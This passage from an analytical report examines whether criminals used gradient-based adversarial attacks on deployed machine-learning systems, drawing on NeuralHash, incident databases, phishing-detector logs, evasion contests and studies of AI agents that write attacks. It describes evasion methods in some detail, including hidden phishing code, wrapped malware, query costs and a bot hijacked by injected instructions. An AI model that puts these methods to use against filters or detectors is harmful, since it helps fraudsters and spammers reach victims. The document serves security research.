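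Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results and was looking for solutions. A longer hash might reduce collisions, but it would also reveal more about the image. Struppek and colleagues had already shown that even a 96-bit hash contains some information about an image's content. Hiding the model would make gradient attacks harder, but Apple had promised that outside researchers could inspect it.

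### Why Apple dropped the plan

In early September 2021 Apple postponed the system. *Apple delays plan to scan iPhones for child exploitation images* quotes a statement in which the company attributed the delay to feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others. Apple abandoned the tool in December 2022, saying that companies could protect children without combing through personal data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead*.

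Apple explained the decision more fully in an August 2023 letter, after a child safety group, the Heat Initiative, asked about it. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) identifies the writer as Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. Apple (2023) called the plan "not practically possible" to carry out without endangering users' security and privacy. In passages quoted by Cult of Mac, Apple argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It also argued that scanning systems make mistakes, and that other platforms had wrongly accused parents over innocent pictures of their babies.

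Apple had tried to answer the surveillance argument in 2021. That August, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system warned that a service could use it with any list of images without users knowing. Forced collisions do not appear in any of the quoted passages, and the privacy criticism had begun before Ygvar published the model. The collisions may have added to the pressure on Apple, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive.

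### Whether NeuralHash was a deployed system

Researchers attacked the NeuralHash model that Apple had shipped on customers' phones, but Apple never launched the scanning service it had announced the model for. So no altered photo ever caused Apple to flag an account or miss an illegal image, and no attacker had to get past the match threshold, the second hash or the human reviewers.

Apple shipped NeuralHash but never deployed the service it was part of, so the attacks on it are best described as research demonstrations. They most resemble Kaspersky's attack on a network similar to the one in its own antivirus product. Skylight's bypass of Cylance's complete product is stronger evidence of a danger to customers.

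The case gives a rare measure of how long a gradient attack takes when anyone can get the model. Cornelius needed about a day at most. The lack of malicious attacks is very weak evidence of what criminals would have done, because they had no running system to attack.

This judgement would change if Apple was using NeuralHash for something else. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that Apple had updated the model on Macs around the end of 2023, a year after it cancelled the scanning plan, and hadn't said why.

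## What the incident records show and what they miss

Databases of AI failures contain few deliberate attacks, and nobody has shown that any of those attacks used gradients. This is some evidence that malicious gradient-based attacks were rare before 2022, but the databases are incomplete, and an optimized attack is harder to recognize than a crude one.

### Searches of the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". At a conference the following February, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients.

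A search for these two phrases is a weak test, because journalists seldom use researchers' terms. An article about Tay is more likely to mention trolls than adversarial machine learning. If criminals had worn glasses printed with an adversarial pattern to get past a bank's face check, a newspaper might well have written about "hackers" or "deepfakes".

*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* describes a broader search that Tuovinen and Halunen made in November 2023, covering the AI Incident Database, three other collections of AI cases and two general databases of cyberattacks. They searched some of the databases for everyday words such as "attack" and "hack" and reviewed the candidates by hand. To count fully, a case needed a reliable report of a real event, a deliberate attacker, demonstrable harm, and a weakness in the AI component itself.

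Only six cases met all four conditions. Another 27 met three of them and part of the fourth, and most of these were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have qualified, but the databases contained too little detail to tell.

Four of the six date from before 2022. They are the abuse of Tay, the Shanghai invoice fraud, small changes to Covid-19 posts that got past Facebook's filters, and a coordinated effort to upload different versions of a suicide video to TikTok. In one of the later cases, Twitter users took over a bot by writing instructions that its language model followed. In the other, someone replaced a software package that the machine learning library PyTorch depended on. That is ordinary software tampering, so it seems to fail the fourth condition. None of the six descriptions suggests that an attacker optimized an input.

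The two general cyberattack databases produced no relevant cases. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that security organizations may not recognize weaknesses in AI systems as vulnerabilities in the usual sense. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Cylance and Proofpoint bypasses both received formal vulnerability notices. But *Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure, describes a growing gap between established disclosure practice and AI security.

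The specialist databases also have problems. AVID, the only one of the four AI collections created to document vulnerabilities, had fewer than 50 entries. Some appeared twice, one contained only placeholder text, and another included text about a different case.

Even well-known cases can pick up errors as they pass from one record to the next. Tuovinen and Halunen, like Raff and colleagues, write that the Shanghai group's fraud obtained $77 million. But that sum is roughly the face value of the false invoices, not what the group earned from them.

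### Phishing pages from July 2022

Because they found so little in the AI Incident Database, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attacks in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers. Their sample is from July 2022, just after the period covered here, but it is still useful evidence about that period because the tricks they found were already old.

The researchers restricted the search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 screenshots. The other 4,500 or so simply looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new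 logo or a site kept changing its background.

On the 100 candidate pages, the attackers most often changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the image (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, and others stretched the logo, replaced it or covered part of it. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". The counts for all the methods add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

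Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these tactics were unlikely to have come from gradient computations, while admitting that they couldn't be certain. The size of the sample sets another limit. Suppose that 3% of all such pages were optimized, that the researchers could recognize every one, and that they saw the pages in random order. The chance of finding none among 100 would be

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

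The sample is good evidence that optimization was not a common method on these pages, but it could have missed a small share that used it. At the rate the researchers found candidates, the full set of uncertain pages would have contained about 200 candidates, so a 3% share would be six pages.

The bigger problem is that the study covered only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker with a good optimization method or a very effective simple trick could have pushed a page's score well into the safe range, where no analyst would have looked at it. The study therefore can't show what the most successful phishers were doing.

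It is also unclear how successful the 100 pages were. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as an incident. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of that entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with that of real sites, but other components of the detector identified them as phishing.

### Cases in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE launched *ATLAS* (2020) in October 2020, so it had to collect most of the early cases after the fact. A year later, *ATLAS* contained 15 case studies (MITRE, 2021). MITRE has since added other incidents from before 2022, including the ID.me fraud.

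Of nine pre-2022 cases in the catalogue, three were malicious attacks: Tay, the Shanghai fraud and the ID.me fraud. Five were research exercises: the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint, Kaspersky's attack on the kind of network it uses itself, the copying of a translation service's model, and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in models inside mobile apps. The ninth, Clearview AI's exposed server, was a leak and didn't involve fooling a model.

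The three malicious attackers all used simple or informed tricks. Of the five exercises, only Kaspersky's was clearly a gradient attack. Skylight used an informed trick on Cylance, and the method used on the copy of Proofpoint's filter is unclear. The other two exercises involved copying a model or tampering with one, which the four classes of method don't cover. These nine cases are only part of the catalogue, so they don't show its exact proportions.

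Even a full count of the catalogue's entries would be a poor measure of how often attacks happened, because the catalogue is meant to illustrate techniques, and one good example of each is enough. Its organizers originally invited case studies from industry and academic researchers who had already published the details or had permission to share them. Security researchers can easily meet that condition, but a company that has just lost money to a fraudster may not want to disclose what happened.

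Raff and colleagues started from the same catalogue and ended with a shorter list of eight examples. They dropped cases that had no other detailed source and cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, then added well-known attacks from elsewhere. The eight include an adversarial sticker for a hat, a sound that fools speaker recognition, and Google's 2011 evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results. The Bing case hardly belongs with the others because, as they note, it needed no machine learning on either side.

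They checked each example for reasons to doubt the danger, such as an easier way to reach the same goal or a test that ignored the rest of the system. Of the eight, only the Shanghai fraud was a crime in which someone fooled a model for money. They objected that better ordinary security, such as in-person registration, would have greatly reduced the risk in that case. Their only reservation about the Cylance bypass was that researchers had found and disclosed it, and no one had confirmed that criminals had used it.

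The selection of incidents excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, so it should have favoured computed ones. Yet the one fraud that remained used purchased portraits and an app that animated them. This modestly supports the view that criminals weren't optimizing.

### What practitioners told surveys

Surveys could in principle count attacks that never became public. But the findings that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from 2020 to 2022 mostly cover what practitioners knew and worried about, and don't give a rate of attacks.

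In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies about adversarial machine learning. Most participants didn't know how to respond to an attack, and poisoning was their main worry. According to Raff and colleagues, only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In 2021, many developers told Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps and found that 41% of those using machine learning did not protect their models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues reported that most of the developers they interviewed didn't understand adversarial machine learning well enough to secure a working system, though a third felt insecure about such attacks.

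These answers make it harder to conclude anything from the fact that companies don't report attacks. A developer who has never thought about attacks on a model is unlikely to be looking for one. If a survey asked such developers whether anyone had attacked their systems, a "no" would often mean only that they hadn't noticed an attack.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* comes closer to counting attacks. Its database of 32 incidents combines earlier reports with newly collected cases. The new cases show that the existing records were incomplete, although 32 is still very few. The paper found that many incidents happened because companies hadn't followed good security and privacy practices. According to the paper, published reports also leave out so much about the company and the application that nobody can properly investigate the attackers' motives.

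### The main cases compared

The table puts the malicious attacks first and the research demonstrations after them.

| Attacker | Target | Access | Class of method | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | Tay, 2016 | Ordinary accounts, instant replies | Simple trick | Racist posts; Microsoft withdrew Tay |
| Sellers of fake trends | Twitter's trends in Turkey, 2015–2019 | Ordinary and hijacked accounts, public list | Informed trick | 32,895 fake trends |
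| Amazon sellers and paid reviewers | Search ranking and fraud detection, 2019–2020 | Ordinary accounts | Informed trick | Misled shoppers, better search positions |
| Sex and gambling advertisers | Image filters on Tieba and Weibo, 2018 | Ordinary accounts | Simple trick, most likely | 4,353 altered images found |
| People re-uploading the Christchurch video | Facebook's matching software, 2019 | Ordinary accounts | Simple trick | An unknown share of the 300,000 copies that appeared |
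| Users disguising vaccine claims | Misinformation filters, 2021 | Ordinary accounts, visible labels | Simple trick | One disguised post had 84,000 views |
| Trickbot and Emotet developers | Antivirus products, 2020 | Unknown | Simple trick, most likely | None traced to the added news text |
| Shanghai fraudsters | Government face check, from 2018 | Modified phone | Informed trick | False invoices worth over 500 million yuan |
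| Eric Jaklitsch | ID.me, 2020–2021 | Same as any claimant | Simple trick | At least $3.4 million lost |
| Yang and colleagues | "Also viewed" recommenders, 2017 | Public counts and suggestions | Optimization, closest to a gradient attack on a surrogate | None |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Perspective, 2017 | Scores | Simple trick | None |
| Skylight Cyber | Cylance, 2019 | Full model | Informed trick | None reported |
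| Silent Break Security | Proofpoint, 2019 | Scores in email headers | Surrogate, method used on it unclear | None reported |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla wipers and lane detection, 2019 | The car's computer | Black-box optimization | None |
| McAfee | Mobileye camera, 2020 | Test cars and a surrogate | Probably a gradient attack on the surrogate; tape by trial and error | None |
| Nassi and colleagues | Tesla and Mobileye, 2019–2021 | Test cars | Informed trick | None |
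| Kaspersky | Network similar to its own product, 2021 | Full model, or features and verdicts | Gradient attack, directly or on a surrogate | None |
| RealAI | Face checks on phones and in apps, 2021 | One photo of the victim | Optimization, probably on a surrogate | None |
| Cory Cornelius and others | NeuralHash, 2021 | Full model | Gradient attack | None; Apple never launched the service |

There is no good evidence that attackers used optimization in any of the nine malicious cases, although an automated search could have produced some of the altered pornography. Six of the ten demonstrations used optimization or probably did, and a seventh, the attack on Proofpoint, may have.

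The contrast partly reflects what researchers find worth publishing, since blurring a picture is not a new method. The table also can't show what share of all attacks used each method, because one row covers tens of thousands of fake trends and another covers one man with a wig.

### How much the record could be hiding

Even if the nine malicious cases were a random sample of all recorded campaigns before 2022, they alone couldn't rule out that a fairly large share of those campaigns used optimization. If 28% had used it, a sample of nine would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

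Unequal reporting adds to the uncertainty. Let $s$ be the share of recorded campaigns that used optimization, and suppose such a campaign was only $r$ times as likely as any other to enter the record. The true share $q$ is then

$$q = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

With $s = 0.28$ and $r = 1$, the true share is also 28%. With $r = 0.1$, it rises to about 80%. A share that high is implausible given what is known about attackers and reporting, but the count alone gives no reason to doubt it.

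Some attacks probably go unreported, because a successful optimized input may look like an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues note on a poster about their study that most of the phishing detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. An optimized page would have been one odd result among thousands. Even an analyst who recovered the altered input might not be able to tell how the attacker made it.

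People also mistake accidental failures for attacks. Raff and colleagues, for example, describe a 2015 incident as an attack, in which Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as gorillas. By the usual account, a user found the labels in his own photo collection, and nobody had tried to fool the classifier.

Failed searches for adversarial examples may be recorded in the wrong category. Facebook's first layer of defence looks for automation and blocks programs that query the system repeatedly in a short time. The company would presumably record such a program as a bot, whether it was copying profiles or optimizing a picture to fool a classifier.

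Companies also have reasons to disclose little about attacks. Tuovinen and Halunen mention that a company might cover up an attack to protect its reputation, and that some reports may exist only in the internal files of security organizations. Microsoft acknowledged the attack on Tay but never explained what its "critical oversight" was. Criminals have even less reason to publish a method that works, whereas researchers advance their careers by publishing one.

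### The traces that fraud leaves

Large frauds are harder to hide than a misclassified picture because someone eventually notices the missing money, and investigators can then seize equipment and question suspects. The Shanghai method became public this way, after prosecutors charged the group and a suspect described the routine. Criminals who sell a method also have to advertise it. A reporter found online groups trading ways to get past face checks, and a program that designed adversarial glasses would probably have appeared there too if it had sold well.

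Security companies were eager to announce attacks on machine learning. Trend Micro and Deep Instinct did so when their only evidence was packaging that suggested an attack or unused code. Discovering a criminal's gradient-based attack would have been excellent publicity, so it is less likely that several companies found such attacks and kept quiet.

Incident records can show that a crime occurred without showing how it was done. The US Department of Justice's announcement of Jaklitsch's sentence didn't explain his method, so it could have read the same if he had worn glasses with a computed adversarial pattern instead of a wig.

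The argument from traces is therefore fairly strong for fraud that made a lot of money and led to a detailed investigation. It is much weaker for spam, where nobody investigates individual messages, and for spying, where the victim may never notice a loss. Tuovinen and Halunen also warn that self-driving cars appear so often in the databases largely because they attract so much attention. The databases could be missing many attacks of every kind on less prominent targets, such as spam filters.

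### Records since 2022

As of late 2026, no malicious gradient attack on a deployed system appears to have been publicly confirmed. Tuovinen and Halunen searched for one and had found none by November 2023. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited no such attack on intrusion detectors.

OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records a finding by the security company Barracuda that attackers had hidden harmless text in more than a million phishing emails. The emails got past both traditional filters and filters that use AI. The attackers used large language models to produce the emails at this scale, but the record doesn't suggest that they computed which words to hide. The technique looks like the old "good word" attack on spam filters, with a language model now supplying the words.

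## Why attackers chose cheap methods

The simplest explanation for the shortage of optimized attacks is that easier ones worked. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect the gain to outweigh the drawbacks, which include the time, expertise and computing required and the risk of getting caught.

Attackers chose cheap methods even though they could afford more expensive ones. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the people attacking Facebook as well funded, with skilled full-time staff and global networks of infected computers, so they could have paid someone to write an optimizer.

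In the Twitter exchange with Biggio, Berlin said that the main expense of an optimized attack was engineering, not computing. An attacker needs a tool that produces many different attacks "with no obvious watermarks". Watermarks here are shared features that would let a security company recognize all the attacks at once.

### When an optimizer pays for itself

Take an invented spammer who pays 10 cents to post each altered picture. Blurred pictures get past the filter 30% of the time, so each success costs about 33 cents. An optimizer would raise the rate to 90% and cut the cost of a success to about 11 cents, but it costs $5,000 to build. If $F$ is the cost of building it, $c$ the cost of each post, and $p_s$ and $p_o$ the success rates of the simple and optimized pictures, the spammer breaks even after $N$ successes:

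$$N = \frac{F}{c/p_s - c/p_o} = \frac{5000}{0.1/0.3 - 0.1/0.9} = 22{,}500$$

The spammer loses money if the filter's owner learns to recognize the optimized pictures before the spammer has recovered the cost of making them. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours, so attackers would seldom have time to recover their costs.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If free software cuts the cost of building the optimizer to $50, the spammer breaks even after 225 successes. If the filter improves and stops 99% of blurred pictures, each success with blur costs $10, and the spammer recovers even the $5,000 cost of the optimizer after about 506 successes.

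The formula suits spam better than an attack on one valuable target, because a fraudster who gets a single attempt at a large sum might pay a lot for a higher success rate.

### How long the queries take

An attacker who has the model needs little time. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), a gradient attack with full access to a standard image classifier succeeded on 99.9% of the test images, taking 20 steps on average.

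An attacker who doesn't have the model has to learn from its outputs. If Keen's Tesla test ran at one query per second, for example, estimating the gradient for every pixel would take about 28 days for a single step of the attack, while one round of a 50-candidate search would take 50 seconds.

The 28-day figure is a worst case, because practical methods sample only some pixels or change many at once in random directions. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes a method that needs two queries per step, whatever the size of the picture.

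In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used random changes to make a research classifier give a chosen wrong label. The table adds the time at one query per second and the approximate price at $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, the rate they quote for a commercial nudity filter.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Time | Price |
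|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 3.2 hours | $22 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 13.8 hours | $113 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 31 days | $6,500 |

Hiding the scores made the attack take more than 200 times as long. More recent methods are faster. By NIST's figure, they need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 minutes. Such attacks were therefore practical wherever a service answered queries freely, but many of the products that criminals attacked did not.

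### What contestants did with free answers

A contest in August and September 2021 gave outsiders the scores from seven phishing detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to change the code so that the detectors rated each page as probably harmless, without changing how the page looked in a browser. Fooling one detector with one page earned a point, and ties went to whoever had made fewer queries.

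| Place | Points out of 70 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

The winners, from Kaspersky, considered training a surrogate model but decided it would take too many queries. They relied instead on "domain expertise and pure chance". After several disguises failed, they guessed that the detectors reacted to an unusual mix of characters. They encoded the phishing page as text and scattered it among verses of the Bible, and the browser reassembled the page when someone opened it.

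Ryan Reeves, who came third, hid his phishing pages inside the code of a harmless page. He found that page by going down a list of the most popular websites until one, Adobe's homepage, got past all seven detectors.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that both teams relied only on their expertise. That is a fair account of the disguises, but both teams also used the scores as a guide, and trying one website after another comes close to a black-box search.

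The contest's query counts are weaker evidence of the time and effort an attack takes than they seem, because the rules rewarded contestants for making few queries. Reeves finished in 12 days on his own, while the two winners submitted their final solution on day 42. The fourth-placed team made about 31 times as many queries as the winners, but Apruzzese and colleagues think the team automated its queries and probably put in little human effort. A criminal who could make queries for free might well have preferred that method.

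The following year, the organizers stopped counting queries against contestants. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests in the phishing track, and the contestant who made the most did not win. This suggests that expertise remained useful even when queries carried no penalty.

Gradient-based attacks did badly in the malware track of the 2021 contest. Another Kaspersky team trained a surrogate on a public collection of files and used its gradients to choose changes to the malware. The altered files fooled the team's own models, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so poor that almost any change evaded it. In Kaspersky's earlier experiment, the surrogates had used the same features as the target, but here the team had to guess which features mattered. The team switched to copying parts of a harmless Windows program and came sixth, partly because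 some altered files failed a test that they still behaved like the originals.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an even simpler method, used by the winners of the 2020 malware contest. The winners embedded each malicious program in another program, and all 50 files got past every detector. One of those detectors had won the contest's defence track after stopping 77% of the malware submitted. It included a layer designed for attackers who learn from repeated queries, but that layer was little use against this method because the attackers didn't need to learn much.

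### Facebook's four layers

The contest detectors returned a score for every page, whereas Facebook's spam detection gives an attacker very little to work with. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, and blocks programs that query the system repeatedly in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
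3. The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, with classifiers for things like nudity and hate speech.

Researchers usually attack the kind of model found in the fourth layer, but a spammer has to get past the first three to reach it. The layers also share information about suspicious activity. If an account looks slightly fake, for example, Facebook may limit how often it can post instead of blocking it. The spammer doesn't see a score and often doesn't learn the decision right away, so a failed post doesn't show which change to try next.

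These obstacles add to the price of a search. Suppose Facebook closes an account after ten test posts and a replacement costs $1. An attack that needs 11,550 queries for one picture would then cost $1,155 in accounts, even if every post returned a score. Without scores, the attack would need 2.7 million queries and cost $270,000.

Spam also earns too little per post to justify much care. Few people who see an advert for fake sunglasses buy any, so spammers have to post in bulk, usually with automation. This exposes them to the first three layers. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated an ordinary user would be harder to catch but would earn little. Apruzzese and colleagues expect such attackers to be rare, though they give no figures for how much spam each layer stops.

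### Easier targets than the model

Even attackers who know everything about a model may find it easier to defeat the system another way, such as by exploiting the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found in the code joining several models. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix these weaknesses. An invalid input that gets past one model can also make later components reveal information about the system, which would make the attacker's search easier.

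They also compare how much effort different inputs require from an attacker. Replacing a picture sent straight to a cloud service is trivial. Fooling a camera with a projection takes equipment and the right conditions, and designing an adversarial patch takes knowledge of machine learning and of the particular model. An attacker would normally start with the easiest method the system allows.

Attackers have little reason to develop a new method while a low-effort one still works, and slow repairs can keep it working for a long time. In some of the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, engineers had to keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data, so weaknesses in the old model could persist.

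### Four conditions for optimization

Optimization becomes attractive when the attacker has a copy of the model or can query it many times, gets fast feedback, fully controls the input, and faces a defence that simple tricks no longer beat. The table applies these conditions to five targets from earlier sections.

| Target | Model or queries | Feedback | Control of the input | Did a simple or informed trick work? | Method |
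|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus products on Scan4You | Plentiful queries | Verdicts | Most of the file | Yes | Packers; no known optimization |
| Cylance | Full model | Immediate scores | Could add any text | Yes | Text from a game |
| Image filters on Tieba and Weibo | A public model to use as a surrogate | Immediate on the surrogate | Every pixel | Yes | Noise, stickers and blur |
| Shanghai face check | No known copy | Pass or fail | The whole video | Yes | Animated portraits |
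| NeuralHash, forcing a match | Full model | Immediate | Every pixel | No | Gradient attack |

Skylight's researchers had almost everything they needed for a gradient attack on Cylance's model, but they didn't use one because a trick based on what they knew about the model worked at the first attempt. With NeuralHash, no simple trick could make a picture match a chosen hash, and outsiders used gradients within about a day of getting the model. This contrast fits well with the explanation that attackers choose the easiest method that works, but it depends on one case in which tricks failed, and the people attacking NeuralHash were not criminals trying to make money.

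Network intrusion detectors meet few of the conditions, since outsiders can't query them or freely set each feature of the traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier studies of whether evasion attacks were practical had ignored how often modern models change. An attack computed against last month's model may no longer work, so the attacker would have to keep computing new ones.

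### Why the costs may not stay high

If attackers avoided optimization because of its cost, they should start using it when it becomes cheap enough. Free software has already removed much of the programming work. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, released the full code for their attacks in 2018. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that optimizers run automatically, so an attacker can compute adversarial examples on a large scale. A spammer could then spread the cost of the tool over many more pictures.

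Attackers can also get models from the products that companies ship. Skylight extracted Cylance's model from its product, Ygvar found NeuralHash in the iPhone's software, and Sun and colleagues found many mobile apps with unprotected models. Evtimov and colleagues note that computing gradients through a known network is still the most efficient way to make adversarial examples, which is one reason companies prefer to keep their designs secret.

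Stronger defences push attackers toward optimized attacks. A filter that learns to recognize blur and stickers makes those methods harder to use but may do nothing to stop computed noise. The absence of optimized attacks against a weak filter is therefore a poor guide to how attackers would respond to a better one.

All of this is plausible, but free tools weren't enough before 2022. The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo could have downloaded Yahoo's model, but they still covered their pictures with visible noise. Expertise may also have been scarce. In Microsoft (2021), the announcement of that year's contest, Christopher Cottrell of Nvidia says the security community lacked practical knowledge about attacking AI systems. He was promoting a contest meant to spread that knowledge, but the surveys of practitioners also suggest this shortage.

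### AI agents that write the attack

AI agents can now supply some of this expertise. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences against adversarial images and asked them to write programs that defeated those defences. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

The best single agent in that version of the study broke 11 of 51 real research defences. Most failures came early, when the agent couldn't convert complicated code into a form that let it compute useful gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a common programming library.

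One model's attempts cost only $0.51 per defence and broke 13% of the defences, which is about $4 per success. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences, and that the newer model Claude Opus 4 broke 30% alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably too low for late 2026.

Agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning published methods.

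*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the economic argument about cyberattacks in general. Defenders have long assumed that skilled labour is too scarce for attackers to tailor an attack to every target. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets at once, and the attacker would profit even if only a few succeeded.

These two experiments are good evidence that optimized attacks now require less work from skilled people, but weaker evidence that unskilled criminals can carry them out. Specialists built the agents in both experiments, and the agents had access to the code or the model they were attacking. Even an agent that writes excellent attack code can't get a score from Facebook or stop it from closing accounts.

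AI also makes simple tricks cheaper, as with the million phishing emails that Barracuda found. If AI lowers the cost of both kinds of attack, criminals may keep using simple tricks as long as enough of them succeed.
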